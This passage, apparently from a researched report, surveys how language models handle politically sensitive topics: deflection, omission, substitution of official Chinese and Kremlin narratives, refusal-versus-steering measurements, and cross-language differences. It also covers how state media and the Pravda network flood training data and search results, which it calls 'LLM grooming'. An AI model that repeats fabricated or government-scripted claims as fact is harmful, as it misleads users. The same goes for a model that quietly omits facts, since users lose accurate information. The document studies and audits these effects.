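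This second comparison is much less convincing. The most common missing word was "review" or "comment", and "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve" were also high on the lists. A teacher might use these words in feedback on an essay plan. V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt, so it may sometimes have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering the original question. The published word lists cover only the sensitive topics, so they don't show whether the same words disappear from answers about global warming. The researchers read R1's more frequent use of words such as "innovation" and "enhance" as a trace of propaganda because these words are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, but they are also common in most writing about policy.

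The method also misses anything the model avoids in its reasoning. About a quarter of the topics on Chinese history led to a refusal or an off-topic answer, yet R1's answers on history closely matched V3's. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself may have gone off topic, in which case comparing it with the answer would reveal nothing.

The evidence for deflection is fairly strong, because DeepSeek's reasoning covered dozens of sensitive topics that its answers avoided. There is only suggestive evidence that the model removed particular ideas, such as transparency, from otherwise relevant answers.

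### What Qwen does with Hong Kong and Tiananmen

News reports often don't make clear which form of control they are describing. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Alibaba's Qwen "doesn't acknowledge" the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and described it as having "no memory" of Tiananmen Square. Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times, and American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it, so the form of control matters to many users outside China.

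"No memory" suggests feigned ignorance. The Hong Kong case is tentatively an omission, because "doesn't acknowledge" best fits a reply in which Qwen describes the protests but leaves out the police violence. The phrase could also describe a reply that changes the subject, which would be a deflection, or one that denies the violence, which would be a substitution.

Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) gives a possible reason for omissions. Researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to describe guidelines for answering a question about China's international reputation, and one of them was to be positive. A model that followed such a rule would tend to leave out unfavourable facts and might replace them with favourable claims. But Qwen3's account of the guidelines may be no more reliable than the reasons models give for refusing.

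### When an omission is systematic

Every answer leaves something out. This is a good defence of an omission in a single answer, but it doesn't explain why a model would leave out the same kind of fact much more often for one country than for others.

An auditor can look for such a pattern by comparing matched topics. Suppose the auditor asks for 150-word accounts of 20 deadly crackdowns on protests in China and 20 elsewhere that are about equally well known. If the model mentions the deaths in 18 of the foreign cases but only 7 of the Chinese ones, the word limit is not a good explanation, because it was the same for every answer. If the model mentions them in only 7 cases in each group, its summaries are poor but show no sign of protecting the Chinese government.

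A high omission rate alone does not show a political preference, as the results in Spanish from Noels and colleagues illustrate. Meta's Llama 3.2 left out at least one expected accusation of harming a development goal for 20% to 55% of people, depending on where they were born, and expected praise for 27% to 56%. Llama 3.1's omission rates for accusations were all below 10%. Llama 3.2 omitted a great deal of both praise and accusations for people from every region, which looks more like a weakness in Spanish than a political preference.

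Even a clear difference between matched topics might arise because the model lacks information about the Chinese cases. The auditor can check by asking directly, in a new conversation, whether anyone died. If the model consistently answers correctly, it had the information and left it out of the summary. If it answers that it doesn't know, it may lack the information or may be withholding it again.

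## Substitution: official narratives and false answers

A model describing a protest where people died may omit the deaths, or it may substitute the false claim that nobody died. That claim may repeat a government's account, or the model may have made it up.

### Official accounts and inventions

Chinese courts have jailed the journalist Zhang Zhan more than once for her coverage of human rights abuses and of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes asking DeepSeek twice why she was in prison. DeepSeek gave almost identical replies, which left out her name and stressed China's "independent judiciary" and the need to respect the law. These replies presented an official account as fact. By contrast, the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist was invented, since the Chinese government has never claimed that he was Japanese.

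An auditor needs different evidence to identify official narratives and invented answers. The auditor can check for an official narrative by comparing the model's answer with published government statements. An invented answer has no published source to compare it with, and any model that knows little about a subject can produce one.

### Completely inaccurate answers

Pan and Xu counted both kinds in a study of nine models. They call an answer completely inaccurate if it fails to convey the key parts of the correct one. An answer about George Orwell's *1984*, for example, must identify it as a novel and name its author. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, fell within the same range as the non-Chinese models, at 8.32%.

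BaiChuan's low rate is somewhat misleading because it refused about 60% of the questions. Refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate answers, or its rate would be far higher. If the 8.32% is a share of all its responses, BaiChuan gave a completely inaccurate answer to about a fifth of the questions it did answer. The same calculation gives about a third for DeepSeek and 9% for ChatGLM, which rarely refused.

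Pan and Xu give an example of each of their three patterns of inaccurate answer: refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In the example of refutation, a Chinese model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng replied that no official information in China indicated that he was a democracy activist, and added that everyone should obey the law. In the example of avoidance, an answer about internet censorship in China did not mention the Great Firewall and stated that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" to create "a clean space". The example of fabrication is the answer about Liu Xiaobo, which added that he was known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

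Under the five-form classification, the answer about censorship is an omission and also a substitution, since it presents the government's description of its policy as fact. The published rates combine all three patterns, so DeepSeek's 22% is not a rate of fabrication.

Fabrications may be ordinary errors. The non-Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers, although no Chinese regulation applied to them, so some of these questions are probably hard. If DeepSeek would have made such errors at the same rate without the regulation, 12 to 16 percentage points of its 22% would still need an explanation.

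Pan and Xu found a smaller gap on less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general lack of ability. But those questions cover subjects such as top leaders and government regulations, and far more text exists about these than about most dissidents. A model that knew little about obscure people could show the same pattern. Comparing dissidents with equally obscure poets would be a fairer test.

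Repeating the question would also help distinguish a trained answer from a guess. A model that doesn't know who Liu Xiaobo was might call him a scientist in one conversation and a novelist in the next, whereas a trained answer would probably stay much the same. Pan and Xu repeated their questions many times, so their data may already be enough for this check.

### Frank's steering scale

Official accounts are easier to study systematically because their slant is predictable. Frank measured how closely answers from nine small open-weight models followed the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. The models came from five laboratories. Eight were Chinese, and the other was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

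The main set of prompts contained 32 questions on eight subjects that are sensitive in China, at four levels of hostility from neutral to provocative. Each had a parallel question about an event or policy elsewhere. Questions about Xinjiang, for instance, had parallels about the American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. Frank also put 16 questions in Chinese, using only the two most hostile levels. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored all 720 responses on this scale:

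| Score | What the answer is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral, with established facts and several perspectives |
| 2 | Balanced, with a slight lean towards the Party |
| 3 | Noticeably from the Party's perspective, with some facts |
| 4 | Strongly framed in the Party's terms, dismissing criticism |
| 5 | Party talking points that deny established facts |

The averages exclude refusals, which scored zero. On the parallel questions, every model averaged about 1. On the questions in Chinese, the averages ranged from 1.08 for Zhipu's GLM-4 to 5.00 for two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

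Part of this contrast comes from the design. The scale detects only the Chinese government's narrative, so an answer that made excuses for the Kent State shootings might still score 1. The Chinese-language questions also had no parallels of their own, so the comparison changes the language as well as the subject.

The human coding is more informative about what the models wrote. It covers 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, and some answers have more than one label.

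| Model | Propaganda | Evasive | Wrong facts | Accurate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 12% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 78% | 41% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 3% | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 59% | 19% | 34% | 0% |

GLM-4 answered accurately or declined openly, and coders found no propaganda in its answers. So a model from a Chinese company does not necessarily repeat the official account, even in Chinese. Phi-4-mini was much less informative, evading more than half the questions, and only a third of its answers were accurate. Ranking the models by number of refusals would have put them in almost the reverse order, because only GLM-4 refused any questions.

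### Refusals and steering in the Qwen family

Frank argues that steering is replacing refusal as the main form of control. The evidence for this shift comes from four Qwen models.

| Model | Released | Refusals (of 16) | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

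Between 2025 and 2026, Qwen's steering scores rose to the top of the scale, which means its answers moved closer to the official account. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that the model had become more open.

Frank calls the trend suggestive. It rests on one judge model and 16 Chinese prompts per model, so the refusal rates of 6%, 25% and 0% represent one, four and no refusals. Even these counts are slightly uncertain. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short censorship scripts that the judge also tagged as resembling refusals, and the human coders found no refusals from Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody checked the perfect scores of 5.00 against human labels, and the judge tended to report more political evasion than people did.

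The evidence that steering is high is stronger than the evidence that it has risen. Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest version tested, already scored 4.33, and human coders labelled nearly all of its answers as propaganda. Refusal may never have been the main form of control in the Qwen family.

A larger and more recent test found a similar division between refusing and steering. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of political questions about China for the model evaluation company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. In one exception, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash replied "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented by the United Nations and others.

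### The same question in another language

The official account often appears in one language and not in another. Four of the models Frank tested, GLM-Z1, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, refused none of the 32 sensitive questions in English but between two and four of the 16 in Chinese. The English set also included the two most hostile levels, so harsher wording does not explain the extra refusals in Chinese. But the human coders recorded no Chinese refusals from DeepSeek-R1-7B or Phi-4-mini, so the automatic count may have mistaken some of their evasions for refusals. The coders did find refusals from GLM-4, which makes the evidence for that model firmer.

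Studies with many more prompts also find that language affects models' answers. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* used 36,000 prompts asking models to write about 60 political issues. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the language of the prompt mattered most. On American governance and foreign policy, the model's country of origin was a better predictor. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger for Chinese models.

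One of the most extreme examples comes from the French company Mistral. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked European companies' models about subjects sensitive in China. Asked in Chinese, Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers. It did so in none of its ten French and ten English answers, and American models did so in 2 of 138. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, sometimes citing Chinese law. Mistral seems unlikely to have chosen this behaviour, and the Chinese text in the models' training data is a more plausible source.

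The effect appears in Russian as well as Chinese. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit in which DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

Models sometimes follow the official account more closely in a foreign language than in the home language. The China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative opinion about China abroad is a risk to national security. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that the answers in Chinese and Danish openly discussed how the Chinese state manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. This is only one question, but it shows why an auditor should not assume that English answers are less affected by the official account.

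A model may treat the language of a question as a clue about who is asking. Ozerov tested this by telling models that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Chinese models generally became less favourable to China when the stated country was the United States. The added instruction concerned only the location, so the language of the conversation can't explain that change.

### Detecting a topic and choosing a policy

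A model that gives the facts in English and an official account in Chinese can hardly lack the facts. Frank describes three steps that lead to the model's response. The model first detects that a question concerns a sensitive subject. A policy it learned in training then determines the kind of response, such as a factual answer, a refusal or an official account. Finally, the model writes a response of that kind.

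Two models asked about Tiananmen Square may both detect that the subject is politically sensitive, and both may have learned from their training text that soldiers killed protesters there in 1989. They differ in what they do after detection, when one writes about the killings and the other writes about the importance of stability.

To test detection, Frank used a classifier, a simple program that sorts items into categories. Its input was the numbers a model uses internally to represent each question. Frank trained it to separate sensitive from ordinary questions on five subjects, then tested it on a sixth. Its accuracy averaged between 94% and 100%, depending on the model, at the point inside each model where it worked best. This suggests that the models represent political sensitivity in general, not just particular words such as "Tiananmen".

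Frank also shows that such a test can easily mislead. The classifier perfectly sorted questions it had already seen, but it did the same for food and technology, and even when Frank assigned the labels at random. With only 48 questions and thousands of numbers for each, a classifier can always find some way to divide them.

A model can detect a subject without knowing the facts about it. The best evidence that a model knew the facts comes from GLM-Z1, which gave detailed, historically accurate answers in English but averaged 3.75 on the steering scale in Chinese. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's written reasoning covered subjects that its answers avoided, which supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows that models always know the facts. If a model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist in every language and conversation, it might not know who he was.

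Comparing models with different training provides evidence about the second step. Zhipu gave GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 the same basic design, but trained GLM-Z1 further to reason before answering. In Chinese, GLM-4 averaged 1.08 on the steering scale and GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) likewise concludes that developers shape models' geopolitical preferences in the later rounds of training, and that these preferences are not simply inherited from internet text. Waight and colleagues (2026) show that the text matters too, in the case of Chinese state media.

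Frank offers another model, Yi-1.5-9B from the Chinese company 01.AI, as a case of detection without a policy. It recognised sensitive questions but refused none in English and about 6% in Chinese. These low refusal rates are limited evidence that Yi has no policy because, as Frank argues, a model can stop refusing and still repeat the official account, and the published steering scores do not include Yi.

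Frank presents the three steps as a description that fits the results, and accepts that models organised differently inside could behave the same way. The description is still useful to an auditor because it separates what a model has learned from what it outputs. Testing only one language, or only whether the model has learned that an event happened, would miss the policy.

CEPA quotes a specific instruction that researchers drew out of Qwen, to keep answers about China "positive and constructive, avoid criticism, and emphasize achievements". If the output accurately reflects Qwen's instructions, such a policy would produce official accounts without any refusals.

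### Official positions in answers about other countries

A policy can also affect answers about countries other than China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, tested Chinese models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to the Party's messages in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some answers left out the country in the question. The switch depended on the topic, not on the country's political system or its relations with China. Significant insertions of official framing were more common in Chinese (about 59%) than in English (24%).

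This seems to conflict with Frank's results, where every model scored about 1 on parallel questions about other countries, but the models and questions were different. Many of Frank's parallel questions concerned particular episodes, such as Kent State, while a general question about how a country treats its opposition may be closer to the subjects that a Chinese developer trains a model to handle carefully.

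Official terms can also appear when the user hasn't asked a political question. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user could easily copy such a term into a document without noticing.

### Aleph Alpha's benchmark

In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark that records substitutions as well as other forms of control. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes the results. The company chose 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. An automatic system classified each answer by whether it gave a balanced explanation, repeated the Party's position, evaded the question or refused.

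Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 70% and Mistral Small for 92%. On general questions that did not directly concern China, the Chinese models' answers were mostly balanced, with some lapses. When asked about censorship in the United States, for example, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending the Chinese approach to the internet.

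The share of balanced answers does not show how often a model repeats propaganda. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. If at least 17% of its responses were balanced, no more than about 16% could have been evasive or followed the Party line. Another model with the same share of balanced answers might refuse nothing and give the official account most of the time. DeepSeek's users would at least know that an answer was missing.

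Aleph Alpha also found that 17% of answers from an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, repeated the Party line. Aleph Alpha attributed this to training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, which made up only about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples, or less than 0.04%. A few examples could matter a lot if they were almost the only ones on a subject, but Jarvis AI rightly treats this explanation as an interpretation, not a proven cause.

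Aleph Alpha competes with the companies it tested. It sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and businesses, so it benefits if they distrust Chinese models. It released its own open-weight model, Kolibri, on 3 October 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*), five days after the benchmark. This does not make the results wrong, and others can check the method and sample answers the company published.

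### Who decides what is balanced

Other tests of political balance also depend on somebody's standpoint, which some researchers state openly. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours state authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Under the first criterion, a true statement can count as leaning towards China. For example, the government says that extreme poverty in China has fallen enormously since the 1980s, and most economists agree.

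In *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), the AI developer Nous Research uses an 803-prompt test to measure how far a model reflects Western values, and calls the test Propaganda_Eval. A low score on such a test could mean that the model repeats falsehoods, or only that it gives social order more weight than most Americans would.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on the sovereignty of Taiwan. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and therefore a party to the dispute. People disagree widely about the correct answers to such questions, but one of the paper's main results does not depend on them. Fifteen of the 17 models took measurably different positions in Chinese and English, which readers in Beijing and Taipei could verify equally easily. However, a model that gives the same official account in every language would pass a test of consistency.

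Using a judge model to decide does not remove the problem. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* gives its judge separate categories for refusing, "reframing key facts", "bending key facts" and lying. These categories usefully distinguish an official framing from a plain falsehood. But the paper also instructs the judge that bias may take the form of agreement with Chinese or Party ideals. Such a judge is unlikely to flag an answer that uncritically repeats an American official's account.

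The judge's assessment may also depend on where a text is said to come from. UZH News' *LLM judgement* reports on a University of Zurich experiment in which four models made 192,000 assessments of texts. The models agreed more than 90% of the time when they were given no source. When the researchers added a fictional source, agreement fell sharply, and all the models, including DeepSeek, showed a strong bias against texts attributed to Chinese authors. An auditor should therefore hide from the judge which model wrote an answer.

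Balance is also the wrong standard for some questions. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and an answer that treated this as a matter of opinion would be less accurate. Governments disagree about Taiwan's status, and facts alone will not settle it, so a good answer explains who holds which position. An auditor can check answers about the 1989 killings against the facts. For Taiwan, the auditor can count how often the model states one side's position as its own, applying the same rule to Beijing, Taipei and Washington.

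## Flooding: state media in training data and search results

A model can give an official account because a developer trained it to, or because that account dominates the available text. Governments produced text in bulk to influence people long before language models existed, and a leak revealed in detail how one local office in China did it.

### Fabricated posts in China

Many people in China have long suspected that the government hires commenters to pose as ordinary citizens online. They call these commenters the "50c party", after a rumour that each post earns 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08). Most journalists and scholars believed that the commenters argued with the government's critics, but nobody could check this against a set of posts confirmed to be theirs.

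In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commenters had sent copies of their posts to the office to get credit for their assignments. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from these emails. Government agencies had written more than 99% of the posts, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone was paid 50 cents per post.

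The posts almost never argued, and in a random sample of 200, none taunted foreign countries or took a side in a controversy. About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. They came in bursts, some just after events that might have led to protests. On the evening after riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people, but they could not measure whether it worked.

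To find similar posts elsewhere, the team looked for accounts with ten or fewer followers that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of the posts from such accounts were cheerleading. The team also privately messaged account holders to ask whether they had experience guiding public opinion online. Among those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of commenters known from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

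The team estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. It scaled up the leaked posts to the whole district, then to the province and the country, in proportion to internet users. The calculation appears inconsistent, because it implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi at one step and uses 14.7 million at the next. Applying the district's rate of 0.531 posts per user throughout would give about 328 million. Either total is small compared with the roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial sites, so the timing of the bursts probably matters more than the total.

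### How volume affects a model

Cheerful posts can distract a person with limited patience. A model doesn't lose patience, so volume affects it in other ways.

Training adjusts a model's weights for every copy of a sentence, so a sentence that appears on 10,000 pages can cause thousands of adjustments in the same direction. Models therefore memorise repeated phrases more readily, as Waight, Yang and colleagues explain in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). Suppose 95 of 100 pages about a party congress call it a great success and five call it a formality. A model that learned from those pages will usually call the congress a success, even if nobody told it to.

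Flooding can affect answers much faster through search results than through training data, because a new page can change an answer without further training. The total number of state media pages matters less in search than whether they are among the few pages returned.

### From Chinese state media to a model's answers

Waight and colleagues traced Chinese state text from the web into models' answers, starting with about 730,000 news articles. Officials had scripted about 531,000 of these and directed newspapers to print them. The rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

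The team compared the articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. A program broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored how much any two documents had in common, from 0 to 1. The team counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. That much similarity was generally enough for human readers to suspect copying.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

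Companies don't publish their models' exact training data, so the team tested what the models had memorised. It gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so they had probably seen the state text in training.

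The next experiment tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, on up to 64,000 extra documents. One copy trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on other Chinese web pages. The researchers then trained all the copies in the same way to follow English instructions.

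A judge model compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a version given no extra Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text made no difference, the judge would pick the copy's answer about half the time. With only 6,400 scripted articles added, it picked the copy's answer almost 80% of the time.

The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, though less so. This suggests that Chinese web text in general has some effect and that government scripts add to it. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the copy trained on the most scripted news called China a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, particularly Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

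The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not how much they changed. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because the copies were trained on the state articles last and recent training tends to influence a model more.

### Comparisons across languages and countries

If commercial models learn from Chinese state media, they should give more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

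The same pattern appeared in other models and was stronger in the larger ones. Judge models rated the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also appeared in answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

The researchers then compared 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. This excluded languages such as Arabic and Spanish, whose online text comes from many countries. For countries with little media freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. For countries with the freest media, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

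This comparison shows only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the trend was specific to questions about the country itself, so it does not simply reflect a warmer tone in some languages. It also remained when the team used Spanish or Chinese answers as the baseline instead of English ones. The team found the same patterns when it used the newest models available at publication to repeat its tests of memorisation, of Chinese against English, and of the 37 countries.

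These results are strong evidence that state media influences models. They don't show how much of a commercial model's slant comes from state media, because nobody outside the companies can retrain their models without the state text and compare the answers.

### State media from 136 countries

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the web's text comes from state media sites. They extracted every page with a known state media address from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training collections, and obtained 118 million articles in 114 languages, of which only 58 million are distinct. FineWeb's creators remove duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, because models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. A model trained on such a collection may therefore process the same article many times.

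The dataset includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as government-controlled outlets. The table shows some of the languages.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of state media pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
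| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media makes up a large share of the pages in some languages because there is little else online. The Uyghur collection has only about 166,000 pages, of which 17.8% come from state media. That figure combines outlets from every country, so it does not measure Chinese propaganda. The outlets include the American government's Radio Free Asia, which the dataset classes as controlled.

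Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Chinese is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but it counts only pages on state media's own sites, while the higher figure also includes copies elsewhere. If only 12% of the material Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news sites, that portion would make up about 0.2% of their collection. The close match with Li and colleagues' figure is partly luck, because the two teams used different collections and lists of sites, but counting by site clearly misses a lot of state text.

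In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share rose sharply after 2024, mostly because independent outlets stopped allowing crawlers to copy their pages. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

State media may have more influence through search. For example, the dataset has about 50 times as many English articles from Russian state outlets as from Ukrainian ones across all subjects. On most Crimean topics, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the facts. A Russian article might say Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says Russia annexed it.

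Li and colleagues tested how state media articles affected the answers of four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They asked in several languages which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and supplied articles with the question. They checked whether the English answer agreed with Wikipedia. Supplying Wikipedia articles improved agreement in seven of eight tests. Supplying state media articles reduced agreement in eight of 16 tests, improved it in two and made no difference in the rest.

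Answers differed most between languages when each question came with English-language articles from a country associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. Combining articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent, but they agreed with Wikipedia even less. Agreement with Wikipedia is an imperfect measure of accuracy when governments dispute who owns a territory.

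### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Censorship also shapes training text by removing material. To look for its effects, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, compared models' answers to questions written in Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. People in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. The same question can be worded identically in both scripts, so its meaning cannot explain a difference in the answers.

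The researchers trained a classifier to recognise sanitised text, meaning text that has passed through Chinese censorship. The training examples came from Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopaedia, and from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. When tested on news, the classifier correctly labelled 93% of articles from Chinese state media and 87% of those from the Chinese-language *New York Times*, or 91% overall.

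They asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, ten times each. They also asked about 491 ordinary nouns as a control. For four models (GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini and Llama 3.2), the classifier labelled significantly more answers as sanitised in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese. Llama's answers about ordinary nouns also differed, so the evidence is stronger for the other three. For both Claude models, the classifier labelled many Traditional answers as sanitised but almost no Simplified ones.

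Answers in Simplified Chinese also expressed significantly less opinion for four of the seven models. But the models gave fewer refusals in Simplified (7,850) than in Traditional (9,835). The study counts a significant difference in refusals in either direction as potential evidence of censorship bias, which helps explain how Ahmed and colleagues could report evidence of bias in every model. The classifier results support their theory better, but only for some models.

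### Websites aimed at chatbots

Unlike Chinese newspapers that print government scripts for people to read, a Moscow-based network called Pravda may be publishing for chatbots. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had earlier warned that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots more than individual readers. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming".

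NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how well flooding works by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less disinformation. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The article also describes trying two of the stories NewsGuard had tested, including one that Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers.

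Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A search on such a subject returns propaganda because few better sources exist. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had spread. Many of these may have fallen into data voids, which could explain NewsGuard's higher rate. The lower rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 prompts.

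The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles is well placed to fill any gap. The network would then have little effect on answers about well-covered events and more on answers about obscure rumours.

Neither test shows that the network's text has changed any model's weights, since the false answers could have come from search. The Alliance says the material enters training data, but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates the data that chatbots retrieve. Companies have updated their chatbots since the 2025 tests, so the rates may no longer apply.

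### Deliberate flooding and by-products

A model can give a user the same answer whether a government flooded its sources deliberately or the slant is a by-product of censored media. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found has so far been largely unintentional. Chinese officials wrote scripts for Chinese readers, other sites copied them, and AI companies collected the copies. State outlets also tend to be free to read, while many independent publishers charge readers or block crawlers. A government's share of the available text can therefore grow even when it publishes no more than before.

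Volume alone does not establish intent. The Zhanggong emails showed intent because they contained instructions to guide public opinion, but accounts of the Pravda network include no comparable documents. An article in Lawfare similarly distinguishes between chatbots picking up widely copied falsehoods by accident and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Both can be information control, but they call for different responses because a government trying to influence chatbots may move its material to new sites when a developer blocks the old ones.

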